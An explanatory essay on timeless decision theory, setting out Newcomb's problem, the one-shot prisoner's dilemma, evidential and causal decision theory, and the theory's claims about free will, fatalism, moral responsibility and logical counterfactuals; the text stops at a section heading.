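# Timeless decision theory on free will and on cooperation in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma

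## The two puzzles and the theories that preceded TDT

Timeless decision theory (TDT) is a theory of rational choice on which an agent should choose as if it were fixing the output of the computation it runs, wherever that computation runs. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), developed it in blog posts in 2009 and at greater length in *Timeless Decision Theory* (2010). He meant it mainly for problems on which the two established theories of rational choice disagree. He also drew conclusions from it about free will and about whether selfish players who meet only once have any reason to cooperate.

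### The one-shot prisoner's dilemma

The prisoner's dilemma is a game for two players, each of whom must cooperate or defect without knowing the other's move. The name comes from a story about two arrested robbers in separate cells. A prosecutor promises each of them freedom for confessing while the partner stays silent, so that silence is the cooperative move and confession the defection. A friendlier version appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997). Bill has a blue cap and would prefer a red one, Rose has a red cap and would prefer a blue one, and each must either hand over the cap or keep it. Let each of them value the cap they have at 1, the other's cap at 2, and both caps together at 3. Handing over is cooperation, and the payoffs (Row's first, then Column's) are these:

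| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Row defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Column cooperates, Row gets 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. If Column defects, Row gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defection strictly dominates cooperation, meaning that it gives Row a better result whatever Column does. The same is true for Column, so players who reason this way both defect and get 1 each, although both could have had 2. Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, the only outcome from which neither player can gain by changing moves alone.

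Row can follow the argument knowing only Row's own payoffs, without knowing what Column wants or whether Column is rational. Urging the players to be kinder does not help, because the payoffs already include everything each of them cares about. If Row cared about Column's loss, Row's payoffs would be different, and Row would be playing a different game.

"One-shot" means that the players meet once, with no later round in which to punish or reward. Repetition gives even a selfish player a motive to cooperate, so cooperation is harder to justify in a single game. In early 1950, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation had two colleagues play a prisoner's dilemma a hundred times in a row, and the players did not settle into steady defection. The mathematician John Nash pointed out to them that this result left open whether defection would be rational in a single game.

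Dominance reasoning compares acts while holding the state of the world constant, which is legitimate only if the acts make no difference to that state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a student who reasons that she will either pass her exam or fail it, that studying is wasted effort either way, and that she had therefore better not study. Her mistake is to overlook that studying changes her chance of passing. Two prisoners in separate cells seem to meet the condition, since neither can influence the other. The issue in Newcomb's problem is whether the absence of causal influence is enough to justify dominance reasoning.

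### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised Newcomb's problem, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. You face two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000, and box B is opaque. You may take box B alone or take both. A Predictor has already forecast your choice. It put $1,000,000 in box B if it predicted you would take only that box, and otherwise left box B empty. In Yudkowsky's version, you have watched a thousand earlier games, with some players taking one box and some taking two, and the Predictor was right every time. The Predictor has since left, and nothing you do can change what is in box B.

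| | Forecast: one box | Forecast: both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| **You take box B only** | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| **You take both boxes** | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

In each column the bottom figure is $1,000 larger than the top one, so taking both boxes dominates. If box B had no back and a friend could see inside, she would know, whatever she saw, that you would leave richer with both boxes. But everyone who took one box went home with a million dollars, while everyone who took two went home with a thousand. The question remains open. In a 2020 survey of professional philosophers, 39% favoured taking two boxes and 31% favoured taking one.

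### Evidence, causes and interventions

Both camps accept that a rational agent maximises expected utility, the average of the values of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. They disagree about which probabilities to use.

Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the rule of choosing the act that would be the best news to learn one had done. It uses ordinary conditional probabilities, where u(x) is the value of outcome x and p(x | a) is the probability of x given that one does a:

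V(a) = Σₓ u(x) · p(x | a)

Suppose that the Predictor is right 99% of the time, both for players who take one box and for players who take both, and that utility equals money. Taking one box then has an expected value of 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, and taking both has an expected value of 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. An EDT agent therefore takes one box, and would do so with these amounts at any accuracy above 50.05%.

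The rival theory needs a way to separate what an act causes from what it merely indicates, and causal diagrams supply one. A causal diagram has a node for each variable and arrows running from causes to their effects. Yudkowsky borrows the method from the computer scientist Judea Pearl and illustrates it with a sidewalk. The season affects whether it rains and whether the sprinkler is on. Rain and sprinkler both affect whether the sidewalk is wet, and wetness affects whether it is slippery. Multiplying the probability of each node given its direct causes yields the probability of any complete state of affairs:

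p(season) · p(rain | season) · p(sprinkler | season) · p(wet | rain, sprinkler) · p(slippery | wet)

Someone who sees a wet sidewalk has reason to think it has been raining, unless they wet it themselves with a bucket of water. The sidewalk is equally slippery either way. Pearl calls wetting the sidewalk an intervention, and represents it by cutting every arrow into the node "wet" and setting that node to the chosen value. This removes the factor p(wet | rain, sprinkler) from the formula and leaves the others unchanged. The probability of rain given that one *makes* the sidewalk wet, which Pearl writes p(rain | do(wet)), is therefore the prior probability of rain, whereas p(rain | wet) is higher. Slipperiness still depends on wetness as before, because only the arrows into "wet" are cut.

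Causal decision theory (CDT) is the rule of choosing the act whose causal effects have the highest expected value. In Pearl's notation it differs from EDT in one symbol:

U(a) = Σₓ u(x) · p(x | do(a))

Other versions, by Robert Stalnaker, Brian Skyrms and David Lewis among others, dispense with diagrams, and on Newcomb's problem they agree.

Applying the formula to Newcomb's problem requires a causal graph with a node for the player's state of mind at seven in the morning. One arrow leads from this node to the forecast, and another from the forecast to the contents of box B. A third leads from the state of mind to the act at eight. This common cause explains the Predictor's record without any arrow from the act to the box. A CDT agent who weighs an act cuts the arrow leading into it, as with the bucket of water, so the contents of the box no longer vary with the act. If q is the agent's probability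 that box B is full, taking one box has an expected value of q × $1,000,000. Taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more for every value of q, so the agent takes both.

Defenders of CDT know that their agents leave with less money. Allan Gibbard and William Harper, whose 1978 paper first compared the two theories, answered that a Predictor who rewards irrationality will of course make irrational people rich. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a causal theorist can even grant that it is rational, before the forecast, to cultivate a disposition to take one box, and still hold that the act itself is irrational. Yudkowsky objects that the Predictor rewards only the choice, regardless of the reasoning behind it. A player who took one box because it came first in the alphabet would also get the million. On his view, an agent who knows this in advance and still makes the choice that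 pays less has a defective decision rule. The objection has force, but it assumes that we should judge a rule by how its followers fare, whereas the causal theorist judges each act by what it causes in the circumstances.

EDT has trouble with a different problem. Yudkowsky imagines a gene that makes people prone to fatal throat abscesses and also makes them like chewing gum. Among carriers, 89% of chewers and 99% of non-chewers die of an abscess; among non-carriers, the figures are 8% and 11%. Chewing protects both groups. But most chewers carry the gene, so learning that one has chewed is bad news, and EDT appears to forbid it. Some defenders of EDT reply with the "tickle defence", on which an EDT agent would chew after all, but proponents of that defence believe it also leads to taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Yudkowsky wanted a theory under which an agent would take one box and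 chew the gum.

### Determinism and free will

The Predictor can succeed only if something about the player indicates, before the choice, what she will choose. Determinism is the broader thesis that the state of the world in the distant past, together with the laws of nature, makes all later events inevitable, including human decisions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism* (2004) gives two reasons to think that we would lack free will if determinism were true. First, acting freely seems to require that one could have done otherwise, but under determinism only one future is possible given the actual past. Second, a free agent should be the ultimate source of her actions, but under determinism sufficient conditions for all of them existed before she was born.

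There are three standard positions on free will and determinism. Libertarians (the term is unrelated to politics here) hold that the two are incompatible, that some people have free will, and that determinism is therefore false. Hard determinists, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines them, agree that the two are incompatible but hold that determinism is true, and conclude that nobody has free will. Compatibilists hold that free will can exist even if everything is determined. The classical compatibilists, including Hobbes and Hume, took freedom to be the ability to do what one wants without obstruction, which a person can have even if their wants have causes. Some recent sceptics reject free will whether or not determinism is true. According to PhilPapers' *free will skepticism*, they argue that indeterminism would make action too much a matter of chance.

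People often confuse determinism with fatalism, the thesis that the outcome will be the same whatever one chooses. The student who declined to study reasoned like a fatalist. Determinism does not support her reasoning. If the past made it inevitable that she would pass, it may have done so by making it inevitable that she would study. If she had not studied, she might well have failed.

Determinism still poses a puzzle for anyone making a decision. Deliberating means comparing several futures and picking one, but if determinism is true, all but one of those futures were impossible from the start. Someone who accepts this may reasonably ask in what sense she controls the result.

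### From Nozick to functional decision theory

After Nozick's 1969 paper, evidential and causal decision theorists argued over Newcomb's problem for decades. Pearl's *Causality*, from which Yudkowsky took his diagrams, came out in 2000. In 2008 Yudkowsky wrote about Newcomb's problem and free will on the blog Overcoming Bias. In the summer of 2009 he sketched TDT on its successor, LessWrong, and Wei Dai, a computer engineer who also wrote there, proposed what became updateless decision theory. An updateless agent chooses in advance the best policy for every observation it might make, and follows that policy whatever it then observes. Yudkowsky's long paper on TDT followed in 2010. In 2017 he and his colleague Nate Soares restated the approach as functional decision theory (FDT), defined in terms of the output of the agent's decision function.

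Two claims for TDT are at issue. The first is that it explains how an agent can control a future that is already determined. In his paper, Yudkowsky traces much of the confusion about free will to a picture that places the agent outside physics, and he expects the puzzle to be solved once the agent is treated as part of physics. The second is that TDT lets self-interested agents cooperate in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. The paper's short abstract lists mutual cooperation among the theory's results without qualification, but the long abstract claims it only "under certain circumstances", so the worth of the second claim depends on how common those circumstances are.

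## What TDT says about free will, and what it leaves unsettled

Yudkowsky's 2010 paper ends with a chapter on choice in a deterministic world, much of it reworked from posts he wrote in June 2008. He takes up the subject because he thinks CDT's appeal comes from ordinary intuitions about change and control, which also make determinism look like a threat.

TDT makes the puzzle easy to see. An abstract computation is a procedure considered apart from any machine or brain that carries it out, in the way that long division is the same procedure on paper and in a calculator. Its output is a mathematical fact. Andy, the agent in the paper's main example, regards his choice in Newcomb's problem as the output of such a computation. His diagram of the problem has a node for that output, with one arrow to his own act and another to the Predictor's simulation of him, which runs the same computation.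 He works out what he would gain if the output were "take one box" and if it were "take both", and the better option becomes the output. But his beliefs and decision procedure already determine the output, so one of the two options he compared was never going to occur.

### The agent inside physics

Much of the confusion, according to Yudkowsky, comes from a diagram that people carry in their heads without noticing. It has one node for physics and a separate node for the agent, each with an arrow to the decision. Suppose that the physical facts leave only one decision possible. Then

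p(decision | physics) = p(decision | physics, agent)

Once the physical facts are given, learning about the agent doesn't change the probability of any outcome, so the arrow from the agent seems redundant. Someone with this picture will conclude that physics makes the decision and that the feeling of control is an illusion. Before mathematical physics, philosophers had a similar worry that the future was already written in a book.

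If determinism is true, the equation is correct, but it would be just as correct if the agent were one of the things that the physical facts describe. Someone who knows the position of the palm, the thumb and every finger learns nothing more from being told where the hand is, yet nobody concludes that the hand does nothing. Yudkowsky uses the example of the hand in *Thou Art Physics* (2008). He observes that people can see how fingers make up a hand but not how atoms make up a person who hesitates and then decides, so they treat the person and the atoms as competing causes. His corrected diagram puts the agent inside physics, where weighing options and giving in to temptation are physical events.

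The paper also compares psychology to aerodynamics. Engineers predict how an aeroplane will fly without mentioning atoms. The laws of aerodynamics add no force to those that physicists describe, yet drag still affects aeroplanes. On this view, psychology is a similar large-scale regularity in physics, and explaining a choice by someone's desires is compatible with explaining it by physical law.

In *Thou Art Physics*, Yudkowsky goes beyond compatibilism to a position he calls "Requiredism", which holds that choice and control require determinism, at least in the parts of the world the agent controls, because a person cannot plan or bring about what she wants amid chaos. This shows that control needs dependable connections between wanting, choosing and getting, but it doesn't show that those connections must hold without exception. A switch that works 999 times in a thousand still gives its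 user control of the lamp. A libertarian such as Robert Kane can also place the indeterminism inside the agent's struggle to decide and leave the rest of the world completely orderly. The agent-inside-physics argument is sound without Requiredism.

### Fatalism and the Author's world

A fatalist might accept that people make their own decisions and still believe that those decisions have no effect on what happens. To show what the world would have to be like for this to be true, Yudkowsky imagines an alien Author who writes a novel and then re-enacts it with living players, using hidden machinery to make history follow the plot. The Author has decreed the Second World War, so if Hitler refuses his part, the machines alter his mind or give another German dreams of grandeur. Fatalism is true in this world, at least about the events in the novel, because the machinery brings them about whatever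 the players choose.

Nobody has found a mechanism in our world that fixes outcomes regardless of what people decide, and determinism does not provide one. Under determinism, laws link each state of the world to the next, so a different decision would have led to different results under the same laws.

Supposing that an agent chose differently already means supposing a break in the law that connected the choice with the agent's earlier state. Keeping later events the same would require further breaks, for which there is no reason. Yudkowsky suspects that people overlook this because of a picture borrowed from relativity. Physicists describe spacetime as a single four-dimensional block that contains every event. People may imagine the block as a painting, in which changing one dab of paint leaves the rest of the canvas as it was, and conclude that a different choice would leave the rest of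 history as it was. Someone who reasoned this way consistently would have to believe that the Allies would still have won the Second World War if a black hole had swallowed the solar system in 1933.

In a smaller example, *Timeless Control* (2008) describes a "Determinator" that, at six in the morning, writes down your choice at seven about whether to switch on a lamp and, as a separate entry, the lamp's state at 7:02. The choice and the lamp's state would then share a cause, but neither would affect the other. In ordinary causation, the state of the world at six affects the lamp only through the state of the world at seven, which includes you and your deliberation. So even if the early-morning state of the world determined everything later, it can still be true that if you had not dropped a glass of water, the water would not have spilled.

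Yudkowsky also claims in this post that nobody could compute the future from the past without computing the present on the way. This is doubtful as a general claim, since astronomers can calculate the date of an eclipse without working through every position of the moon in between. The reply to fatalism does not depend on this claim, because the moon still has to pass through those positions however the astronomers do the calculation.

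### Determining the future without changing it

Yudkowsky accepts that nobody can change a future that has only one value, but holds that nobody needs to. Change is a difference between the states of one thing at two times. An egg that is whole at seven o'clock and broken at eight has changed, but "the egg at eight" has only one state, so it never changes.

*Timeless Control* argues that giving up determinism would not alter this. Suppose a lamp's state at exactly 7:02 could change from off to on. The change would have to happen in a second kind of time, with the lamp at 7:02 being off at one moment of this second time and on at a later one. But its state at each moment of the second time would also be fixed, and changing that would require a third kind of time. If control is defined as requiring a single moment to change, then it is impossible in every world, deterministic or not.

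He therefore wants decision theorists to stop saying that decisions change the future and to say instead that they determine it. By "determine" he means that the outcome depends on the decision, which can be true even if earlier events determined the decision. The paper describes the future as already written, with us as its writers.

Yudkowsky supports this by comparing the future with the past. In *Timeless Control*, he imagines a woman who rescues three toddlers from a burning orphanage. An hour later, a critic denies her any moral credit because the past is now fixed and she can no longer have chosen differently. The critic's reasoning is absurd. Yudkowsky asks why a fixed future should take away the freedom of a coming choice if a fixed past does not take away the freedom of a past one.

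This is a good reply to someone who thinks that the mere existence of a fact about tomorrow makes us unfree. Incompatibilists have a different worry. They can say that the rescuer was free because nothing before half past six had settled what she would do, and that her choice became fixed only by her making it. Determinism implies that something had settled it long before, and the parallel between past and future gives no reason to think that this leaves her freedom intact.

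### Control and the future-in-isolation

People who say they want to change the future usually mean something sensible. They want to change what Yudkowsky calls the "future-in-isolation" of some part of the world, which is what would happen to that part if nothing outside disturbed it. When a rock is rolling down a hill, its future-in-isolation is to reach the bottom. If someone stops it halfway and leaves, its future-in-isolation is to stay there. If another passer-by then tips it over, its future-in-isolation is again to reach the bottom. The rock's future-in-isolation has changed twice, although what actually happens to the rock has not changed. This is possible because the future-in-isolation is a property the rock has at a particular time, just as an egg can be whole at one time and broken at another.

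Control is then a relation between two parts of the world, the controller and what it controls. If nothing could alter the future a thing would have in isolation, nothing could control it. But if a thing's future is fixed only because the whole world is deterministic, other parts of the world can still control it. Nothing controls the world as a whole, since nothing outside it can disturb it. A soul that acted on matter from beyond physics would not change this, because the soul and the physical world together would form a larger whole that also had only one future.

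The definition is incomplete, as Yudkowsky partly admits. The ground alters an egg's future when the egg smashes into it, but nobody would call that control. The philosopher Daniel Dennett's condition for control, from his 1984 book *Elbow Room*, would exclude the ground. It requires that a controller can drive the controlled thing into whichever of its normal states the controller wants, and the ground does not want anything. Self-control is also a difficulty, because if Mary is alone, the future-in-isolation of the whole of Mary stays constant while she masters her temper. Yudkowsky says that Mary's prediction of her own future changes. One could also divide Mary into a part that plans and a part with bad habits, which would make her self-control an ordinary case of one thing controlling another.

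The paper then discusses a version of Newcomb's problem that Martin Gardner published in *Scientific American* in 1974. Box B is now transparent and contains a piece of paper with a large whole number on it. The player gets $1,000,000 if the number is prime, but cannot find out whether it is. The Predictor wrote down a prime if and only if it predicted that the player would take only box B. Gardner remarked that the player obviously cannot turn a prime number into a composite one, or the reverse, by an act of will, so the choice seems even less able to affect the prize than in the original problem.

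Yudkowsky agrees that nobody can change whether a number is prime, but adds that nobody can change their own decision either. Given an exact problem and an exact decision procedure, the decision is the fixed result of a calculation, just as the answer to a primality test is. If being fixed were enough reason to ignore something when choosing, the player would have to ignore her own choice and all its effects. The two-boxer therefore has to rely on a different premise, that the choice has no causal influence on what is in the box, though this does not prove that the player should take one box. Gardner's change to the story makes the contents look more fixed but gives no further support to the causal premise.

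### The sense that one could do otherwise

Someone who accepts all this will still feel, when deciding, that several futures are open. Yudkowsky's *Possibility and Could-ness* (2008) explains this feeling by starting with simple planning programs. A programmer supplies a starting state, a goal, and a list of actions with their results. The program collects the states it can reach from the start, then the states it can reach from those, until the collection includes the goal. If there is a route from San Jose to San Francisco and another from San Francisco to Berkeley, it marks Berkeley as reachable from San Jose. It has to treat the actions as available from the outset, or it would have nothing to search.

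Yudkowsky thinks that human brains do something similar, and that when the brain marks a state as reachable, the person experiences this as "I could do that". A decision procedure will only ever produce one output, but it has to search to arrive at it. It works out that X would follow if it output A and that Y would follow if it output B, and if it ranks Y above X, it outputs B. In that case A was never going to happen, but the procedure could not have determined this before it finished. The open futures are part of the agent's representation of the world, and they appear open because the agent is still computing its decision and is uncertain of the result.

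He illustrates the consequence with a man at the edge of a cliff who is not suicidal. The man can truthfully say that he could jump, since he would go over the edge if he chose to. It may also be physically impossible that he will jump, if his brain is such that he will never choose to. In another sense of "could", a thing could happen if it has some probability. "I could have a heart attack at any time" uses this sense, and adding "if I wanted to" makes it absurd.

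A program can mark actions as reachable without having the concept of possibility, so the explanation need not be circular, even though "reachable" looks like another word for "possible to reach". The program needs only a list of actions and a table of results, and it can mark an action that it will never take. The account can therefore explain why a deliberating creature comes to think about what it could do. Explaining what makes such a thought true is harder, and for that Yudkowsky relies on the phrase "if I wanted". He infers the psychology from how planning programs work and offers no experiments on people to support it.

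The computer scientist John McCarthy had already given a similar explanation. *Simple Deterministic Free Will* (McCarthy, 2005) argues that the mechanism that chooses is deterministic but computes with a non-deterministic theory, and that people have a sensation of free will because they can observe by introspection the stage at which their options are laid out. In an earlier essay, McCarthy (2000) proposed that free will comes in degrees and kinds, and that useful robots would need some of it.

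In *The Ultimate Source* (2008), Yudkowsky says that a person feels free when she believes she can carry out any of several actions without interference, does not yet know which she will take, and is judging their consequences by her own emotions and morals. On this account the feeling is usually accurate, though it can be wrong if, for example, somebody has locked the door. A commenter on the post objected that nobody had ever doubted that people have this kind of control. The objection does not undermine his explanation of the feeling, but it means that sceptics about free will could accept the explanation in full.

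### Older compatibilists and Drescher

Most of these ideas are old. David Hume argued in his *Enquiry* of 1748 that people can be answerable only for actions that come from something lasting in their character. R. E. Hobart's 1934 article *Free Will as Involving Determination and Inconceivable Without It* developed this into a position very close to Requiredism. G. E. Moore suggested in his 1912 book *Ethics* that "I could have done otherwise" may mean "I should have done otherwise if I had chosen", which is Yudkowsky's reading of the man on the cliff. Yudkowsky adds an explanation of why a mind that plans would form such thoughts.

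Dennett comes closest to the argument about change. In *Freedom Evolves* (2003), he holds that when someone ducks to avoid a flying brick, she avoids the blow she foresaw. Creatures in a deterministic world can become good at avoiding what they foresee, so "determined" does not mean "unavoidable". The concept of the future-in-isolation generalizes this idea. In its terms, the blow is what would have happened if she had not moved.

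Computer scientist Gary Drescher's *Good and Real* (2006) is nearer still to TDT because it treats determinism and Newcomb's problem together. Drescher pictures the universe as a static block and argues that choice is not futile in it, because a choice can be a means to an end even though neither can change. He contrasts machines that merely respond to situations with "choice machines", which select an action by evaluating what would follow from each option. He then argues that the connection between means and end need not be causal, recommends taking only box B, and extends the reasoning to cooperation. Drescher thus combined a defence of choice under determinism with an argument for one-boxing before TDT, though Yudkowsky cites the book only in passing, as one of several recent alternatives to the established decision theories.

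Yudkowsky's interest in the subject is older than both. In *Free will*, a message to a mailing list, Yudkowsky (1997) claimed that everything people say about free will is an artefact of how they view causality, because people talked about it long before they knew any physics. Other philosophers, including the philosopher of physics Jenann Ismael, have reached compatible conclusions without TDT. *Physics and Free Will* (Ismael, 2014) introduces a book whose central theme is that physics gives us no reason to think we are unfree.

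### What a causal theorist can accept

A causal decision theorist can accept nearly all of the argument. The CDT diagram of Newcomb's problem already places the player inside the causal order, with an arrow from her state of mind to her act. CDT concerns the effects of acts, and the examples of the glass, the lamp and the rock are all about effects. It does not require the Author's machinery or a future that changes. The account of "could" needs only one change, which is to replace "suppose that the output of this procedure were A" with "suppose that I did A".

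A causal decision theorist would object to one step in Yudkowsky's argument. When a CDT agent weighs an act, it cuts the arrows that lead into the act, as if something outside the diagram had intervened. Yudkowsky regards this as another way of placing the agent outside nature, since a causal diagram of the whole universe would include everyone who might intervene in it. The causal theorist can answer that cutting arrows is a method for working out what would follow from an act, and does not imply that the act has no causes. A TDT agent also sets a node directly, the one for the output of its computation, so if the method were objectionable in itself, it would be objectionable in both theories.

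A narrower version of the complaint still applies, because a CDT agent reasons differently about itself than about other people. It expects others who take both boxes to find box B empty, but when it chooses, it treats the contents of its own box B as independent of its choice. A TDT agent uses the same diagram for itself as for anyone else in its position, which Yudkowsky counts in TDT's favour. The causal theorist will reply that predicting a choice and making one are different tasks and may require different suppositions.

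The more important disagreement is about how much a decision determines. In CDT it determines the effects of the act, while in TDT it determines the output of a computation and everything that depends on that output, including the Predictor's earlier forecast. This amounts to a kind of control over the past. That extension is TDT's contribution, but the answer to fatalism does not need it. A person may take both boxes, agree that her choices determine her future, and deny that they determine the contents of box B. The first claim made for TDT is therefore largely correct about the chapter but gives the theory too much credit. Yudkowsky does explain how an agent can control a future that is already determined, but his explanation does not depend on TDT.

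### The consequence argument

Peter van Inwagen set out the most discussed argument for incompatibilism in *An Essay on Free Will* (1983). If determinism is true, what we do follows from the laws of nature and the distant past. The laws and what happened before we were born are not up to us, so what we do is not up to us either.

Van Inwagen also gave a formal version. Let N(p) mean that p is true and nobody has, or ever had, any choice about whether it is. Let P₀ be the complete state of the world at some time before there were people, L the laws of nature, and A any true statement about what someone does. He uses two rules. Rule α allows us to infer N(p) if p is necessary. Rule β allows us to infer N(q) from N(p) and N(if p, then q). The argument runs:

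1. Necessarily, if P₀ and L, then A. (This follows from determinism.)
2. N(if P₀, then if L, then A), from 1 by rule α.
3. N(P₀), since nobody has a choice about the distant past.
4. N(if L, then A), from 2 and 3 by rule β.
5. N(L), since nobody has a choice about the laws.
6. N(A), from 4 and 5 by rule β.

Van Inwagen's argument does not depend on leaving the agent out of physics. He can grant that A came about through the agent's own deliberation, and that something else would have happened if she had decided differently. Yudkowsky's replies to the fatalist therefore do not refute the argument, and anyone who rejects its conclusion must reject a premise or a rule of inference.

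Rule β, as van Inwagen first stated it, is invalid. Thomas McKay and David Johnson showed this in 1996 with a coin that nobody tosses. Nobody has a choice about whether the coin fails to land heads, because nobody can make a tossed coin land heads. The same holds for tails. The two rules then imply that nobody has a choice about whether the coin lands neither heads nor tails, although anybody could have changed that by tossing it. Van Inwagen accepted the counterexample and strengthened his definition of N so that the rule holds, so it does not refute the argument.

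A better reply is to ask what it means to have a choice about something. David Lewis pointed out in 1981 that "I could have broken a law of nature" has two readings. The stronger is that I could have done something that itself violated a law or caused a violation, which nobody has the power to do. The weaker is that I could have done something such that, if I had done it, some law would have been broken shortly beforehand. A compatibilist needs only the weaker claim. Yudkowsky is committed to something similar when he says that a different choice would violate the law connecting the choice with the agent's prior state. If N(p) means that p would have been true whatever anyone had chosen, then either step 3 or step 5 is false, because a different choice would have required a different past or a slight breach of the laws. TDT also lets a defender of free will suppose that a computation had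 a different output, but this relies on the most disputed part of the theory and gains them little when Lewis's reply is available.

Van Inwagen would object that this changes the subject, because showing that something else would have happened if she had chosen differently does not show that she was able to choose differently. In 1968, Keith Lehrer gave the example of a man with a pathological dread of red sweets, which remind him of drops of blood. He would take one if he chose to, but he cannot bring himself to make that choice. Moore's analysis implies that he could have taken the sweet. Yudkowsky's treatment of the cliff similarly seems to imply that the man could jump, even though it may be physically impossible for him to choose to.

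The posts contain material for a reply, although Yudkowsky does not use it for this purpose. In *The Ultimate Source*, the person who runs into the burning orphanage would have stayed out if she had needed to prevent a nuclear war from the building next door. Her deliberation responds to reasons, while the dread of red sweets does not, or not enough. Compatibilists such as John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza base responsibility on this kind of responsiveness, which separates the rescuer from the phobic where Moore's conditional does not. An incompatibilist will still say that, given the actual past and laws, the rescuer had only one option, and that is true if determinism is true. The remaining dispute is whether freedom requires more than one option in that sense, and neither Yudkowsky's chapter nor TDT contains an argument that would settle it.

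### Manipulation and deserved blame

Someone can accept that her choices make a difference, understand why they feel free, and still wonder whether anyone deserves blame. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility*, judging a person responsible roughly means attributing certain powers to her and seeing her behaviour as arising "in the right way" from her exercise of them. Yudkowsky describes such powers in some detail, while Derk Pereboom's manipulation argument is about what counts as the right way.

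Pereboom, in *Living Without Free Will* (2001), tells four stories in which Professor Plum kills Ms White for selfish reasons. In the first, neuroscientists produce his reasoning from moment to moment by remote control. In the second, they programmed him at the start of his life to reason selfishly. In the third, his community trained him to do so as a child. In the fourth, he is an ordinary man in a deterministic world. In every story Plum satisfies the usual compatibilist conditions, because he acts on his own desires, approves of them, and would have refrained if his reasons had been different enough. Most readers judge that he is not responsible in the first story. Pereboom finds no relevant difference between each story and the next, and concludes that Plum is not responsible in the fourth either.

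Yudkowsky addressed a version of this challenge in *Causality and Moral Responsibility* (2008), in which an alien creates Lenin, knowing that Lenin will enslave millions. Yudkowsky answers that Lenin would still be a jerk. A commenter pointed out that compatibilists usually distinguish a manipulated agent from one who is merely determined, and that philosophers who treat the two alike tend to be incompatibilists. But Yudkowsky's answer resembles a respectable reply that Michael McKenna made to Pereboom in 2008. McKenna starts with the ordinary determined man at the end of Pereboom's series of stories and works backwards. If it is not clear that this man lacks responsibility, and the stories do not differ in any relevant way, then it is not clear that the manipulated Plum lacks it either.

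*The Ultimate Source* helps make this easier to accept. In it, Yudkowsky argues that events have long causal histories and that it is a mistake to look for a single true cause. A good upbringing may have caused someone to enter the burning building, but it is no less true that her own decision caused it. By the same reasoning, the neuroscientists' guilt need not reduce Plum's. This reply conflicts with a common judgement, however. Chandra Sripada and other experimental philosophers have found that most people hold manipulated agents less responsible.

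One could instead use TDT's vocabulary to look for a difference between the stories. If the neuroscientists direct Plum throughout, the killing depends on the output of their decision procedure as well as his, and they could override whatever he was about to conclude. If they programmed him decades ago and left, the killing depends on his procedure alone. This difference would excuse Plum in the first story but not in the second. The answer is only partial, because Pereboom later revised the first story so that the neuroscientists intervene once, just before Plum starts to reason, and make his reasoning more selfish. Plum then does the rest himself, so the revised story differs from the second mainly in when the neuroscientists intervene.

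These cases rest on the idea that a person who deserves blame must be the ultimate source of what she does. Galen Strawson argues in *The Impossibility of Moral Responsibility* (1994) that nobody can be. We act as we do because of how we are, so to be ultimately responsible for our acts we would have to be responsible for how we are. That would require an earlier choice, which would have come from how we were at the time, and so on without end. Indeterminism does not help, because chance would not make us responsible for how we are.

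Yudkowsky accepts that we cannot be the ultimate source of ourselves. *The Ultimate Source* says we would have to write our own lives as a novelist invents a character's, without first being influenced by them, and that not even a time machine would make this possible. He infers that the feeling of freedom cannot have meant this. That is a reasonable conclusion about the feeling, but Strawson's conclusion is about what people deserve, and it could be true whatever the feeling means.

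Peter Strawson gave the best compatibilist reply in his 1962 lecture *Freedom and Resentment*. He observed that we excuse people who acted by accident or in ignorance because their conduct showed no ill will. Determinism does not imply that nobody has ill will, so it does not excuse everyone. Pereboom can answer that this describes when we blame people, and that it may still be unfair to make them suffer for a character they did not choose. He allows blame that protects people or helps the wrongdoer reform, and rejects only the kind that someone supposedly deserves just for having knowingly done wrong.

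TDT has no premises about desert, so it doesn't settle which of the competing views of moral responsibility is right. It ranks options by the expected value of their results, using the agent's own values. Rosen (1999) explains in *Responsibility and Moral Ignorance* that a sceptic about responsibility need not doubt that many acts are wrong, because whether an act is wrong is a separate question from whether the agent is blameworthy. A TDT agent could accept Galen Strawson's conclusion and go on making the same choices, unless it valued giving people what they deserve.

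## Supposing that a fixed computation came out differently

A TDT agent in Newcomb's problem compares two outputs, and the one it does not return is impossible in the way that 2 + 2 = 5 is impossible. Decision theorists call the supposition that the agent returned it a logical counterfactual. TDT relies on logical counterfactuals both to extend an agent's control to the Predictor's earlier forecast and to justify cooperating with a copy.

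### An impossible supposition

A dry sidewalk could have been wet if the weather had been different or someone had brought a bucket, but a fixed computation could not have come out differently without a breach of arithmetic. Yudkowsky describes two calculators, one in Mongolia and one on Neptune, both set to multiply 678 by 987. You have been reliably told that the answer is either 669,186 or 669,168. You think each answer is equally likely, yet you are sure that the screens will agree, and inspecting both machines completely would not remove this link. If you knew everything about the starting state of two dice, by contrast, you would learn nothing more about one from seeing the other land. Yudkowsky therefore adds a node to the diagram for the product itself, with an arrow to each screen.

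Using that node to infer what one screen shows from the other is harmless, but setting it to a chosen value may not be. The product is 669,186. If it were 669,168, subtracting one from the other would give 18 = 0, dividing by 18 would give 1 = 0, and multiplying by a million would give 1,000,000 = 0. Valid reasoning from this supposition can prove that a full box is empty, or anything else, which logicians call explosion. Any agent that supposes a false output for its own procedure risks the same problem, because its code and the rules of arithmetic together determine the output.

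The usual semantics for counterfactuals, due to Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis, doesn't help, because it makes every conditional with an impossible first half true. "If the procedure returned 'take both', box B would be empty" is then true, and so is "if the procedure returned 'take both', box B would be full".

### Ignorance of one's own output

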